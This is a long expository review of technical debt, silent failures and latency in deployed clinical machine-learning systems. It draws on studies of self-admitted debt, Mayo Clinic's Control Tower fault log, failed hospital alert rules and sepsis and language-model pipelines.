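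WardRisk's team might score 6 for data, 5 for model development and 5 for infrastructure, but monitor the model only by checking its accuracy by hand each month. Its final score would be 0.5, because the final score is the lowest of the four totals. Good code tests therefore can't make up for missing monitoring. Breck and colleagues treat a score of 1 or less as a warning that reliability may have serious gaps, and a score above 5 as exceptional. But they chose the tests and cut-offs from experience at Google, and a score describes only one system. To find out how common technical debt is, researchers have mostly counted traces of it in public code.

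### Shortcuts that developers admit

Programmers sometimes admit to a shortcut in a code comment, such as "TODO make this code simpler". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine-learning projects on GitHub with 318 other projects, all written in Python. The machine-learning projects dealt mainly with self-driving cars, games, images, sound and text. Among 1.9 million comments, a text classifier flagged 1.87% of those in the machine-learning projects as admissions of debt, against 0.93% in the others.

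Bhatia and colleagues read 611 of the machine-learning comments that the classifier flagged and set aside about 40% as false hits, bare "todo" notes or remarks they couldn't interpret. They assume that errors are equally common in the other projects, which is doubtful because the classifier was trained on ordinary software and, as Aljohani and Do (2025) note in *PromptDebt*, produces false positives on machine-learning comments. The gap between machine-learning and other projects would probably remain, though, since discarding 40% of the machine-learning hits and none of the others leaves 1.12% against 0.93%, a ratio of 1.2.

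Bhatia and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations of the gap. Machine-learning files were less complex than the others, but developers rewrote them much more, and the files with admissions had changed the most for their size. They conclude that the gap remains after allowing for this. However, they examined each factor separately, so frequent rewriting could still account for part of it.

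A replication, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), found a smaller difference. It covered 159 of the same machine-learning projects, including their later history, and 159 newly chosen ordinary projects. Admissions of technical debt made up 4.10% of comments in the machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.27. Both percentages are far higher than in the original study, although the classifier was the same, so the absolute figures don't mean much.

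The results on timing are even less stable. Bhatia and colleagues reported that admissions of technical debt appeared after a median of 10 days in machine-learning files and 1,405 days in other files. Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the measurement about four years later and got 441 days for machine learning. They suggest that teams had deleted their early experimental files in the meantime.

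Bhatia and colleagues also found that developers' admissions of technical debt disappeared sooner from machine-learning code, after a median of 1.1 years, compared with 4.1 years in other code. But those figures almost match the median ages of the projects, 1.15 and 4.16 years, and 52% of the machine-learning removals happened when the whole file was deleted. The faster removal may therefore have little to do with developers fixing the debt.

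One finding fits the 2015 argument that debt stays until a team deliberately removes it. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that developers eventually removed about half of all admissions of debt, but fewer than 5% of the first admissions in each file. This was also true of ordinary software, so it isn't specific to machine learning.

Bhatia and colleagues classified 367 of the comments by subject. Unfinished or missing features, which some researchers don't count as technical debt, made up 36%, and untidy code made up 30%. Configuration debt, one of the categories of Sculley and colleagues, accounted for 12%. In one example, a developer wrote that "300 iterations seems good enough". Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024) sorted 443 comments from 100 projects into 41 subtypes in *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*. Tang, Khatchadourian and colleagues added seven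 categories in *An empirical study of refactorings and technical debt in Machine Learning systems*, after reading changes in which developers restructured their code.

All of these counts miss the debt that nobody has noticed. A WardRisk developer might write "TODO: stop filling in 1.6 for lactate", but nobody would write a comment about a test that the laboratory will rename next year. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that developers can't admit a debt that their process doesn't reveal, though this is reasoning, not a measurement. Bhatia and colleagues excluded debt in data and models, where Sculley and colleagues located much of the problem. Counting admissions also makes a careful team that writes down its shortcuts look worse than a careless one. None of these studies measured how many hours anyone lost to the debt.

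### Renting a model from a supplier

Many developers now build on large language models, usually rented from a supplier over the internet. Aljohani and Do examined Python files that use rented models, collected in January 2024, and found that developers admitted technical debt in 1.77% of 340,840 comments. In a sample of 998 admissions, 66 concerned prompts (the written instructions given to the model), 45 the model's settings, 43 the software frameworks around it, 21 its cost and 6 its further training. The other 817, more than four-fifths of the sample, did not specifically concern language models. Selvanayagam and colleagues found admissions in 3.95% of comments in language-model projects, about the same as in other machine-learning projects.

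A supplier's model is an unstable dependency in the sense Sculley and colleagues gave the term, and *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measures some of the work this causes. Kim found 22,555 code changes on GitHub that moved a project away from a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was withdrawing, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement notice. The suppliers gave between two weeks and a year of notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a project moving only after the shutdown by about 60%.

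In 94% of the projects that moved to a new model, developers had written the model's name directly into the code. The median change was six added lines when a project relied only on prompts, but nearly 700 lines when the developers had fine-tuned the model. Only 8% of the moves were to another supplier. Kim's line counts leave out the time spent checking that the new model still behaves correctly, and the method can't find projects that stopped working.

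Sculley and colleagues recommended keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input. A hospital can do this with a rented model only until the supplier withdraws that version, but it can run its own locked model indefinitely. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers may also change a model's behavior unannounced, by updating its parameters or safety rules while its address and version name stay the same. It proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the application's own standards. Dingler cites a test of GPT-4 on a single task, in which the March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%.

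*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that, for models whose parameters are public, no single signal reliably predicts which questions a new version will start getting wrong. A team therefore has to find these errors by running its own tests, which is laborious. Dingler thinks many teams avoid this because of the price, since a developer pays the supplier for every trial of a prompt, while tests of ordinary code cost almost nothing to repeat.

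### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews can reveal problems that developers haven't noted in code comments. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. They recruited 63 mainly by messaging professionals on LinkedIn and paid another 28 through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Most lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and 12% mentioned experience in health care.

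Of the 91 respondents, 77% said they monitored their live systems. Naveed and colleagues report that 47% "preferred" automated techniques, 19% manual ones and 9% user feedback, while 2% combined them. These figures add up to 77%, so they appear to be shares of all respondents. Among those who monitor, about 61% use automated techniques and a quarter do it by hand. "Preferred" is misleading, because they were asked which techniques they used, and some monitored manually because they couldn't find a suitable tool.

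Seventy percent of respondents had run into problems in live systems, most often poor model performance, followed by slow responses. About three-quarters of those who monitored their systems had run into problems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. Perhaps monitoring reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, as the idea of silent failure would suggest, or perhaps teams start monitoring after something has gone wrong. A single survey can't establish which explanation is right.

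Detecting and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and at least three days for about 40%. These are recollections, and they can't include problems nobody detected.

Only about a third of the respondents described difficulties with monitoring. They complained mainly about extra work, including false operations alerts, and about setting up the tools. Just 8% of the difficulties concerned data quality or availability, which includes missing outcome labels. That is surprising because hospitals can wait a long time for labels, but it may reflect how few respondents came from health care.

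Monitoring looks less common in earlier research. Naveed and colleagues cite a survey of 188 practitioners in which Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because an engineer who monitors one model out of ten would answer yes in the newer survey. Naveed and colleagues also cite interviews by Shankar and colleagues, in which 18 engineers described keeping models running as repetitive, manual teamwork. Interviews can explain why this work is hard, but 18 people are too few to show how often it is.

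Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, compiled 34 issues that might cause debt in machine-learning code and assessed their relevance in focus-group discussion with practitioners. The results can improve a checklist like the ML Test Score, but they still rely on expert judgement.

### Reviews of research and industry writing

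Much of what engineers know about monitoring appears in blogs, white papers and product guides, which ordinary academic reviews leave out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 research publications and 36 pieces of industry writing. It found that methods for tracking accuracy and drift were more mature than those for concerns such as fairness, and that the literature often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face.

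A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues considered only systems in production and drew on 57 industry sources and 37 academic ones. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. No source covered a whole system from its data to its users, and evidence on generative AI came mostly from industry writing and vendors' claims.

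Sculley and colleagues recommended that systems respond to faults automatically. According to the 2026 review, software now does much of the watching and notifying, but people still do much of the configuring of monitors, investigating causes and deciding what to do. The two reviews share some authors, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent reviews would be. Both also count only what people publish, so they may miss companies that monitor well but never write about it, and vendors have an obvious interest in praising their own tools.

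In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 research papers on how monitoring can use information from outside the model. They stress that some shifts in the data are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. In their example, a sudden drop in younger users' visits to a shopping site might be caused by a marketing campaign aimed at older customers, a rival's sale or a broken data feed, and each calls for a different response. Engineers often write monitoring rules from personal judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes, so colleagues can't reuse them. Such undocumented rules add to the maintenance burden that monitoring is supposed to reduce.

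### Which claims have measurements behind them

The table sets the main claims of Sculley and colleagues beside the closest measurements in these studies.

| Claim | Closest measurement | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems carry extra debt | 1.3 to 2 times as many admitted shortcuts as in other code | How much debt nobody has noticed |
| Debt stays until teams remove it | Developers removed under 5% of first admissions | Whether the remaining shortcuts do any harm |
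| Settings accumulate debt | 12% of classified admissions | How often wrong settings cause failures |
| Inputs that others control can change and break a system | Thousands of forced moves between language models | How often ordinary data feeds change |
| Live monitoring is critical | People who monitor report more problems | Whether monitoring finds them or follows them |
| Entanglement, correction cascades, undeclared consumers and feedback loops | None | How common they are |
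| Maintenance is difficult and expensive | Lines of code changed when a supplier retires a model | Staff hours, compared with other software |

The last row is the paper's central claim. Testing it would require several years of records of the hours teams spend on comparable systems with and without machine learning. Until someone collects them, a hospital can use this research to decide what to check, but not to estimate how many staff it will need.

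## Silent failures and outages: error logs and case reports

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) published a log of one model's faults from 2019 to 2023 at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and described the routine they used to monitor it. Their paper provides some of the month-to-month detail about failures in a single running system that is mostly missing from code comments and surveys.

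### Control Tower

The model, Control Tower, estimates which hospital patients need palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness and help patients decide on treatment. Mayo introduced it in 2018 at its two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. The developers trained it to predict palliative care consultations using gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It takes 126 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs and medical history, and the hospital's software calls it about 80,000 times a day.

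*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for a trial of the system, describes how the scores reach clinicians. Between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, an operator reviews the ranked patients and once a day emails the palliative care team the 12 with the greatest need, a number that matches the team's capacity. Only patients scoring at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 100 qualify. A member of the team then records whether they agree with each suggestion.

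This arrangement catches patients wrongly included on the list but not those wrongly left off. If a missing test result lowers a patient's score from 12 to 5, another patient takes their place on the list. The email still contains 12 names, so the specialists have no reason to think that anyone has been omitted.

### The dashboard and its readers

The team built a dashboard with five screens:

- The opening screen plots each day's risk scores for the past two weeks and compares them with scores on the training data.
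- A table of inputs gives the distance of each from its training values, and also its importance to the model, so that staff can deal with the shifts that matter most.
- A history of every input since deployment marks significant changes in red, at a cut-off that would flag about six of the 126 by chance.
- A similar history covers the proportion of missing values.
- A line graph counts the calls to the model each day, since a count of zero would point to a broken pipeline.

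None of the screens show whether the predictions were right. The team had planned to collect outcomes, such as whether patients went on to receive palliative care, but that required a separate data pipeline and other work took priority. This was deliberate technical debt, and the team monitored the scores instead.

The average prediction rose by 0.005% a day over about two years, which Faust and colleagues consider functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points, which is a lot when a score of 7 makes a patient eligible for review. If they mean a fraction of the score itself, the rise is negligible. Either way, without outcome data the team couldn't tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

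Four people took month-long turns checking the dashboard every Monday and Thursday. The model's developer didn't take a turn, because their job was to retrain the model when necessary. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong, which comes to 9 to 17 hours a year. That isn't much time, but it leaves out the six months it took to build the dashboard and the time spent investigating faults, which Faust and colleagues don't report.

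People reading the dashboard could disagree about whether a 5% shift in an input needed action, so whoever was on duty emailed the others about any shift and they decided together. A fault that began just after Thursday's check could go unseen for four days. Repairs depended on the hospital's IT department, which usually fixed infrastructure problems the same day but took up to a week when some of its staff were furloughed during the pandemic.

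### Fourteen faults

Four simple checks would cover most of what went wrong. An uptime test requests a score every few minutes and alerts operations if none comes back. A daily call count compares the number of scores with the usual number. The other two checks track the share of missing values and the distribution of each input. The dates and faults below come from Faust and colleagues, but the checks and debt categories are inferences from their descriptions.

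| Date | Fault | Cause | Simplest check | Debt category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Aug 2019 | All requests failed from 1:45 to 6:00 a.m. | Database refresh | Uptime test | Pipeline |
| 27 Nov 2019 | Server restarted without warning to the team | Server | Uptime test | None |
| 24 Jul 2020 | Extra traffic made predictions time out | Data interface | Daily call count | Pipeline |
| 15 Feb 2021 | Generic server error | Data interface | Uptime test | Pipeline |
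| 8 Apr 2021 | Model errors after an upgrade | EHR upgrade | Uptime test | Unstable input |
| 30 Jul 2021 | Team fixed a troponin fault that had shifted scores | New laboratory code | Share of missing values | Unstable input |
| 15 Sep 2021 | Competition for computing power reduced score updates | Server | Daily call count | None |
| 5 Jan 2022 | Late refresh caused errors in morning scores | Database refresh | Uptime test | Pipeline |
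| 16 May 2022 | Server errors after a security certificate update | Certificate | Uptime test | None |
| 7 Nov 2022 | Reorganized diagnosis tables broke a query | Data structure | Uptime test | Unstable input |
| 8 Nov 2022 | Slow database held up the queue | Database | Daily call count | Pipeline |
| 21 Mar 2023 | Failed request about ward changes slowed the system | Data interface | Daily call count | Pipeline |
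| 5 Apr 2023 | Accidental code change altered a data format | Data structure | Uptime test | Glue code |
| 1 May 2023 | Fault in the service that runs the live feeds | Data interface | Uptime test | Pipeline |

Data interfaces caused four of the 14 faults, the database three, servers two and changed data structures two. A certificate, an EHR upgrade and a laboratory code caused one each. Thirteen of the faults began in what Sculley and colleagues call the "plumbing" around a model. Only the troponin fault was discovered through a shift in the data's statistics, and that shift came from a code rather than a change in the patients. An uptime test would probably have caught nine of the faults, and a daily call count another four.

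These checks can miss failures. Faust and colleagues explain that the database behind Control Tower stopped responding every night during its refresh. A gap of four and a quarter hours would remove about 18% of the day's scores if calls came evenly, but a daily count would not flag it because every day would be short by the same amount. An uptime test would miss a late refresh if the service kept answering while yesterday's scores stayed on the screen. To detect that, the team would have to check the age of the data.

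How much an outage matters depends on how people use the scores. A failure between 1:45 and 6:00 a.m. matters little for Control Tower if the scores are back by the time the operator starts at 8. WardRisk pages nurses through the night, so the same outage would make it miss four hourly runs when fewer doctors are on the ward.

The technical debt categories fit some log entries better than others. The eight pipeline and glue code entries match the argument that finding errors in data pipelines and recovering from them is difficult and costly. Three more involve inputs that somebody else changed. The restart, the certificate problem and the competition for computing power are routine IT trouble that could affect any hospital software.

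Most of the log therefore supports the less controversial half of the 2015 argument, that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software. None of the 14 entries shows entanglement, a correction cascade, an undeclared consumer or a feedback loop. This is weak evidence against those mechanisms, because they don't produce error messages and so would be unlikely to appear in this log.

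### The troponin code

The fault fixed in July 2021 is a real case similar to WardRisk's renamed lactate test. Laboratories file each kind of test under a code, and Control Tower identified troponin results by the codes in its training data. When clinicians began using a new code, the results filed under it no longer reached the model. The missing results caused no visible failure, since many patients never have a troponin test.

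The team noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests. Suppose 30% of patients had a result at first, and the share fell steadily to zero over 20 weeks as wards changed codes (both figures are invented). A two-week graph would show a drop of three percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation. After ten weeks, the share would be half that in the training data. The dashboard compares current data with training data to catch slow changes like this.

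The distribution of troponin values would have been less useful, because the results still arriving under the old code could look normal while their number shrank.

A fall in testing can also have a harmless cause, such as a campaign against unnecessary blood tests. The quickest way to check is to ask the laboratory how many troponin tests it ran under any code. If its total is steady, the results exist but aren't reaching the model.

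The team fixed the problem by linking the new codes to the existing troponin input, without retraining the model. Faust and colleagues don't report how long the fault lasted or how many patients' scores it changed.

Retraining could have made matters worse. Faust and colleagues use almost the same case to argue against models that update themselves, because such a model would learn a new meaning for the missing results when the right fix is to restore them. Retraining would help with the recalibrated thermometers in the WardRisk example, because every patient still has a usable temperature. But a model retrained without troponin would lose a useful input, and its scores might stabilize enough that nobody looked for the cause.

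Linking the codes is safe only if the old and new results are on the same scale, which they weren't when CHARTwatch's hospital changed its troponin test. If Mayo's new code had been for a test with a different scale, the link would have replaced missing values with wrong ones, and the share of missing values would have returned to normal.

Troponin was an unstable data dependency in Sculley and colleagues' terms, because the people who chose the code didn't run the model. The case also resembles their product-number example.

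### Warning the clinicians

Mayo's team used four colours to tell clinicians the system's condition. Blue meant that everything was working, and green meant a minor change, such as a new screen layout. Yellow meant that performance might have suffered, for example because the scores were a day old, and that clinicians should use the tool at their discretion. Red meant that they should not use it until the team had fixed a serious error, such as a completely missing input.

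A late database refresh fits yellow, and the broken diagnosis query fits red if the model was running without diagnoses. The troponin fault is harder to place, because the scores were up to date and the input was only partly missing. The colour also depends on whether anyone has found the problem, so the status was presumably blue until the team noticed the fall in troponin tests.

Day-old scores are tolerable for palliative care, where needs often develop over days. They would be useless for WardRisk, which predicts the next 24 hours, so its team would have to use the red status much sooner. Mayo's choice of colours also carries some risk of confusion, because a red status means that nobody should rely on the list, while red beside a patient's name means that the patient needs attention. The Control Tower screen that Wilson and colleagues describe marks patients in red if they score 7 or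 more, in yellow from 4 up to 7, and in green if palliative care has already seen them.

### What the log leaves out

Faust and colleagues call their log a convenience sample. They compiled it from emails between the IT staff who ran the system and the data scientists responsible for the model, so it contains only faults that someone reported by email. A server error tends to prompt an email quickly, but a drifting input prompts one only if someone looks at the dashboard, which came into use around mid-2021, after the log's first five entries. The ratio of 13 to 1 therefore probably overstates the share of faults that come from infrastructure.

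Fourteen entries in 44 months is about one every three months. That rate is a minimum, and it counts log entries rather than events, since the nightly refresh kept recurring but was logged only when somebody raised it. The entries don't record durations, numbers of patients or harm. Faust and colleagues sort their errors into infrastructure problems, explained shifts, unexplained shifts and loss of performance, but with no outcomes to compare against, they were unlikely to detect a loss of performance. The log also covers only one model, at an institution that could spare four data scientists to look after it.

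CHARTwatch gives some support from a second hospital. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that 20 of its 52.5 hours of downtime were for planned work and 32.5 came from unexpected events such as database and network failures. Unreliable database connections had already caused trouble during silent testing, when the model still used medication records and nurses' notes. The team removed both sources, which were underused, and performance did not suffer. But CHARTwatch's operations alerts go out when a script fails, so its record has the same bias towards visible faults.

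### Clinical alerts that stopped

Some of the best-documented silent failures occurred in clinical alerts that follow fixed rules, such as reminders to order a test, and involved no machine learning. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated malfunctions in four such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the size of each fault by modelling the number of alerts on normal days, allowing for weekends and long-term growth, and comparing the count during the faulty period with the model's estimate.

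| Clinical alert | Estimated error | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 9,774 too few | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Researchers graphed all 201 alerts |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users complained |
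| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users complained |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so these numbers far exceed the number of patients affected. Users reported the excess alerts almost at once. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained a suggestion to order a mammogram. Both cases of missing alerts lasted more than two years because doctors who saw no reminder had nothing to report.

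Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid, and the rule recommended a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule also applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts declined slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. The troponin case had the same mechanism and the same gradual onset.

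The lead alert stopped because somebody, apparently by mistake, had added conditions on gender and smoking to the rule for two-year-olds without specifying which values should count, so the conditions were never true. By the time Wright and colleagues found the gap, someone had removed the conditions, again without recording it. The hand-kept change log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and the automatic one was faulty, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes to see what had happened.

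The antiplatelet fault began when a server restarted. A separate service that sorted drugs into classes came back up with a database problem and classified no drug as an antiplatelet. The hospital's software then recommended aspirin and similar drugs to people already taking them. Users noticed straight away, but the teams needed weeks to find the cause. Control Tower's log also contains a restart, and the Boston case is a reason not to treat such entries as only downtime, since a service can give wrong answers after it restarts.

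To see whether other hospitals had similar trouble, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen blamed upgrades of the record system, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on alert performance. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the proportions don't generalize, but the causes match several in Control Tower's log.

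Later work found the same causes elsewhere. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified malfunctions from several organizations and found that updated code sets and system upgrades were recurring problems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases in which alert rules mishandled a drug's route (the way a patient takes it), often because a list of routes included some that don't carry the drug through the whole body. Some of these faults suppressed alerts and others produced false ones. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that changes in hospital policy and clinical recommendations also cause malfunctions.

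A changed code breaks simple rules as well as learned models, so the troponin fault is not good evidence that machine learning creates a new kind of maintenance problem. But the result is harder to see in a learned model. The amiodarone fault eventually removed enough alerts to show on a graph, about 29% of the expected number over the whole period. If a model loses one of its 126 inputs, many scores may move by a few points each, and Control Tower's daily email would still list 12 patients.

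A researcher found the amiodarone fault when running the system on test patients who should have triggered the alert. A hospital could run a similar, simple check, which Control Tower's dashboard lacked, by sending an invented patient with a known correct score through the live system every day. Staff would have to update the invented patient's record whenever the hospital changed how it recorded real patients' data. An invented patient whose troponin result stayed under the old code would have kept getting the right score, so the check would have missed the fault.

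Kopanitsa's study of four deployed systems provides broader evidence that data pipelines matter. Worsening performance was more consistently associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients, and missing inputs and late data gave early warning. Kopanitsa anonymized the systems and worked mainly with monthly figures, so the study can show that missing data and poor scores occur together but not which renamed code or slow feed was responsible.

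### Six months of wrong results

Most of the faults so far left something missing, late or in excess, but data can also keep arriving and be wrong. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports such a case from an interview with a computer scientist who had worked in the IT department of a medical institution. The institution's laboratory system was "generating wrong results for six months", and nobody noticed until a researcher using the data remarked that they made no sense.

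The story is one person's recollection, with no date, no named institution and no description of the errors. The faulty system wasn't a prediction model, but any model that read its results would have used the wrong numbers. That model would have passed an uptime test and shown normal call counts and few missing values. Of the four simple checks, only the distribution of each input could have caught the fault, and only if the errors pushed the results in one direction or spread them out. If the system had been attaching correct results to the wrong patients, the distributions would have looked normal.

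## Latency and stale data: measurements and operations alerts

Uptime tests and input distributions can look normal while a model scores patients on old data. To detect this, a team has to measure how long data take to get from the patient to the person who acts on the score.

### Where the time goes

That delay has six parts: recording, transfer, queueing, computation, display and human response. In the invented timeline below, WardRisk still runs every hour and needs one second per patient. But to reduce the load on its servers, the IT department now copies laboratory results to WardRisk only every four hours, at 08:00, 12:00 and so on.

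| Time | Event | Part of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | A nurse draws blood | | |
| 09:05 | The laboratory files a lactate of 5.0 in the EHR | Recording | 55 minutes |
| 12:20 | The 12:00 copy finishes | Transfer | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 13:00 | The next hourly run starts | Queueing | 40 minutes |
| 13:00 | WardRisk gives the patient 19% | Computation | 1 second |
| 13:02 | The page reaches the charge nurse | Display | 2 minutes |
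| 13:30 | A doctor arrives at the bedside | Human response | 28 minutes |

The doctor arrives five hours and 20 minutes after the nurse drew the blood. A dashboard that timed only the model would show a response time of one second, although the sample was almost five hours old. Copying the results every hour would send the page two hours earlier.

Doctors could read the lactate result in the EHR from 09:05. If one of them did and started treatment, the page at 13:02 adds nothing. If nobody opened the chart, the page is the first warning, almost four hours after the result was available.

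Each scheduled step delays data by half its interval on average and by the full interval at worst. A copy made every four hours therefore adds two hours on average, and an hourly run adds another half hour. Starting each run when a copy finishes would remove the second delay.

Some of the data's age comes from the ward's measurement schedule. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that staff on CHARTwatch's ward routinely measure vital signs at most every four hours, so an hourly model may score a patient four times on the same readings. CHARTwatch also divides each stay into six-hour windows and averages repeated values within a window. If a patient's breathing rate is 16 and later 28 in the same window, the model uses 22. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad reading but hides part of a sudden change.

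### Published timings

Mayo's Control Tower originally rescored patients whenever their laboratory values changed. Faust and colleagues report that this was too much for the hospital's computers, so the team switched to updating the scores every four hours and accepted the risk of outdated data as a fair compromise. A new result now takes about two hours on average to be included in a patient's score, which matters little for a list that an operator emails once a day.

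In interviews with 20 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues found that model developers often didn't know what computing resources the live system would have or how quickly it had to respond.

A model at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) estimates the risk that a hospital patient will die after surgery (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*). One data feed refreshes the list of surgical patients every 15 minutes, and another extracts their clinical data every six hours. A newly booked patient can therefore appear on the list within minutes with a score that uses old blood results. This setting left time to spare, because an average of 16.4 hours passed between the data transfer and the start of surgery.

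UCLA also lost some accuracy by using the live feed. Its database for current data had limited capacity and each input took work to connect, so the team cut the model from 58 inputs to 32. The smaller version had an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.925 for the full version, though the two were tested on somewhat different patients.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke's Sepsis Watch pulls data every five minutes and updates each patient's risk every hour. A separate set of fixed rules checks every five minutes whether anyone meets the criteria for sepsis. The system has no direct connection to bedside monitors and uses only values that a nurse has verified, so any wait for verification adds to the five minutes between data pulls.

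COMPOSER, a sepsis model in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, scores patients every hour. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that they chose this interval so that enough data would be available for each prediction. The clinical alert appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart, which can take a minute or an hour. The team sent the alert to nurses partly because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time.

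Stanford's *DEPLOYR* framework can run models on a timer, for example every 15 minutes, or when a clinician acts in the EHR, such as by signing an order. Triggered runs avoid the wait for a schedule, but if the result is an interruptive alert, the EHR waits for the model's reply, and a slow model could hold up the clinician. DEPLOYR takes its inputs from the live record database because the research warehouse is several processing steps behind. Stanford's team ran twelve models this way without showing anyone the results, but the main text reports only how well they predicted, not their response times. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a later model that used the same framework, also hidden from clinicians.

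*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside design that took a median of 3.09 milliseconds to assemble the inputs, compute a score and explain it. An earlier version had allowed 65 milliseconds for scoring and explanation, because each prediction needed a network call to another server. The timings come from stored patient data and leave out delivering the data and returning the score to the chart. CHARTwatch's median of 151 seconds covers a whole script, which finds the ward's current patients, extracts their records, cleans the data and scores everyone. The two figures cover different steps, so they don't show which system is faster.

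### Language models in the pipeline

The Hyperscribe software listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's chart, using rented language models. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports a median processing time of 8.1 seconds per segment of audio. The slowest stage, in which a language model identifies what the conversation requires in the chart, took a median of 5.9 seconds, and 5% of segments took longer than 16.3 seconds in that stage.

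These figures come from the logs of the live system. The 8.1 seconds appear to leave out two earlier steps, transcribing the audio (median 1.1 seconds) and identifying the speakers (1.6 seconds). They also leave out the length of the segment, which is adjustable. If segments lasted a minute, the first words of each would take more than a minute to reach the chart.

The failure rates come from experiments that ran seven versions of the software on 823 stored cases. In these, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, usually because a language model returned output in the wrong format. The software retries failed connections and malformed output up to three times each. Retries recovered 94.2% of the errors, leaving about 0.4% of attempts unfinished, for a reported completion rate of 99.6%. The experiments measured how often language models return unusable output, but not how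 often a clinic's network or record system fails during a visit.

Each retry also takes time, so retries may explain both the high completion rate and the occasional long waits. The team avoided reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to keep response times predictable. Shah and colleagues consider the speed clinically acceptable, but they give no limit for what counts as acceptable. Four of the nine authors, including the first, work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the study.

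The San Diego team added a language model to COMPOSER to reduce false clinical alerts. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used the language model only when COMPOSER's score was uncertain, between 0.5 and 0.75. It then searched the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of illnesses that resemble it. In a silent trial, 58% of the combined system's warnings were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and both caught about 71% of sepsis cases.

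Waiting for somebody to write a note could delay the warning. Shashikumar and colleagues reduced the wait by letting the system read unfinished notes. Patients with higher scores skipped this step, so a delay was possible only where the first score was least reliable.

### What to measure

An average is a poor basis for an operations alert because a few slow runs can distort it. CHARTwatch takes 197 seconds per run on average, but three-quarters of its runs finish within 194 seconds. A team should track the median for the usual speed and the 95th or 99th percentile for the slow cases.

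Rare delays can affect many users. If 5% of Hyperscribe segments take more than 16.3 seconds in one stage, and slow segments occur independently, a consultation with 20 segments has a 64% chance of including at least one slow segment.

Latency percentiles leave out scores that never arrive, because those scores have no duration. If WardRisk scores 70 of 80 patients quickly and skips the rest, its timings look excellent. The team therefore has to compare each run with the list of patients on the ward and count missing scores as late.

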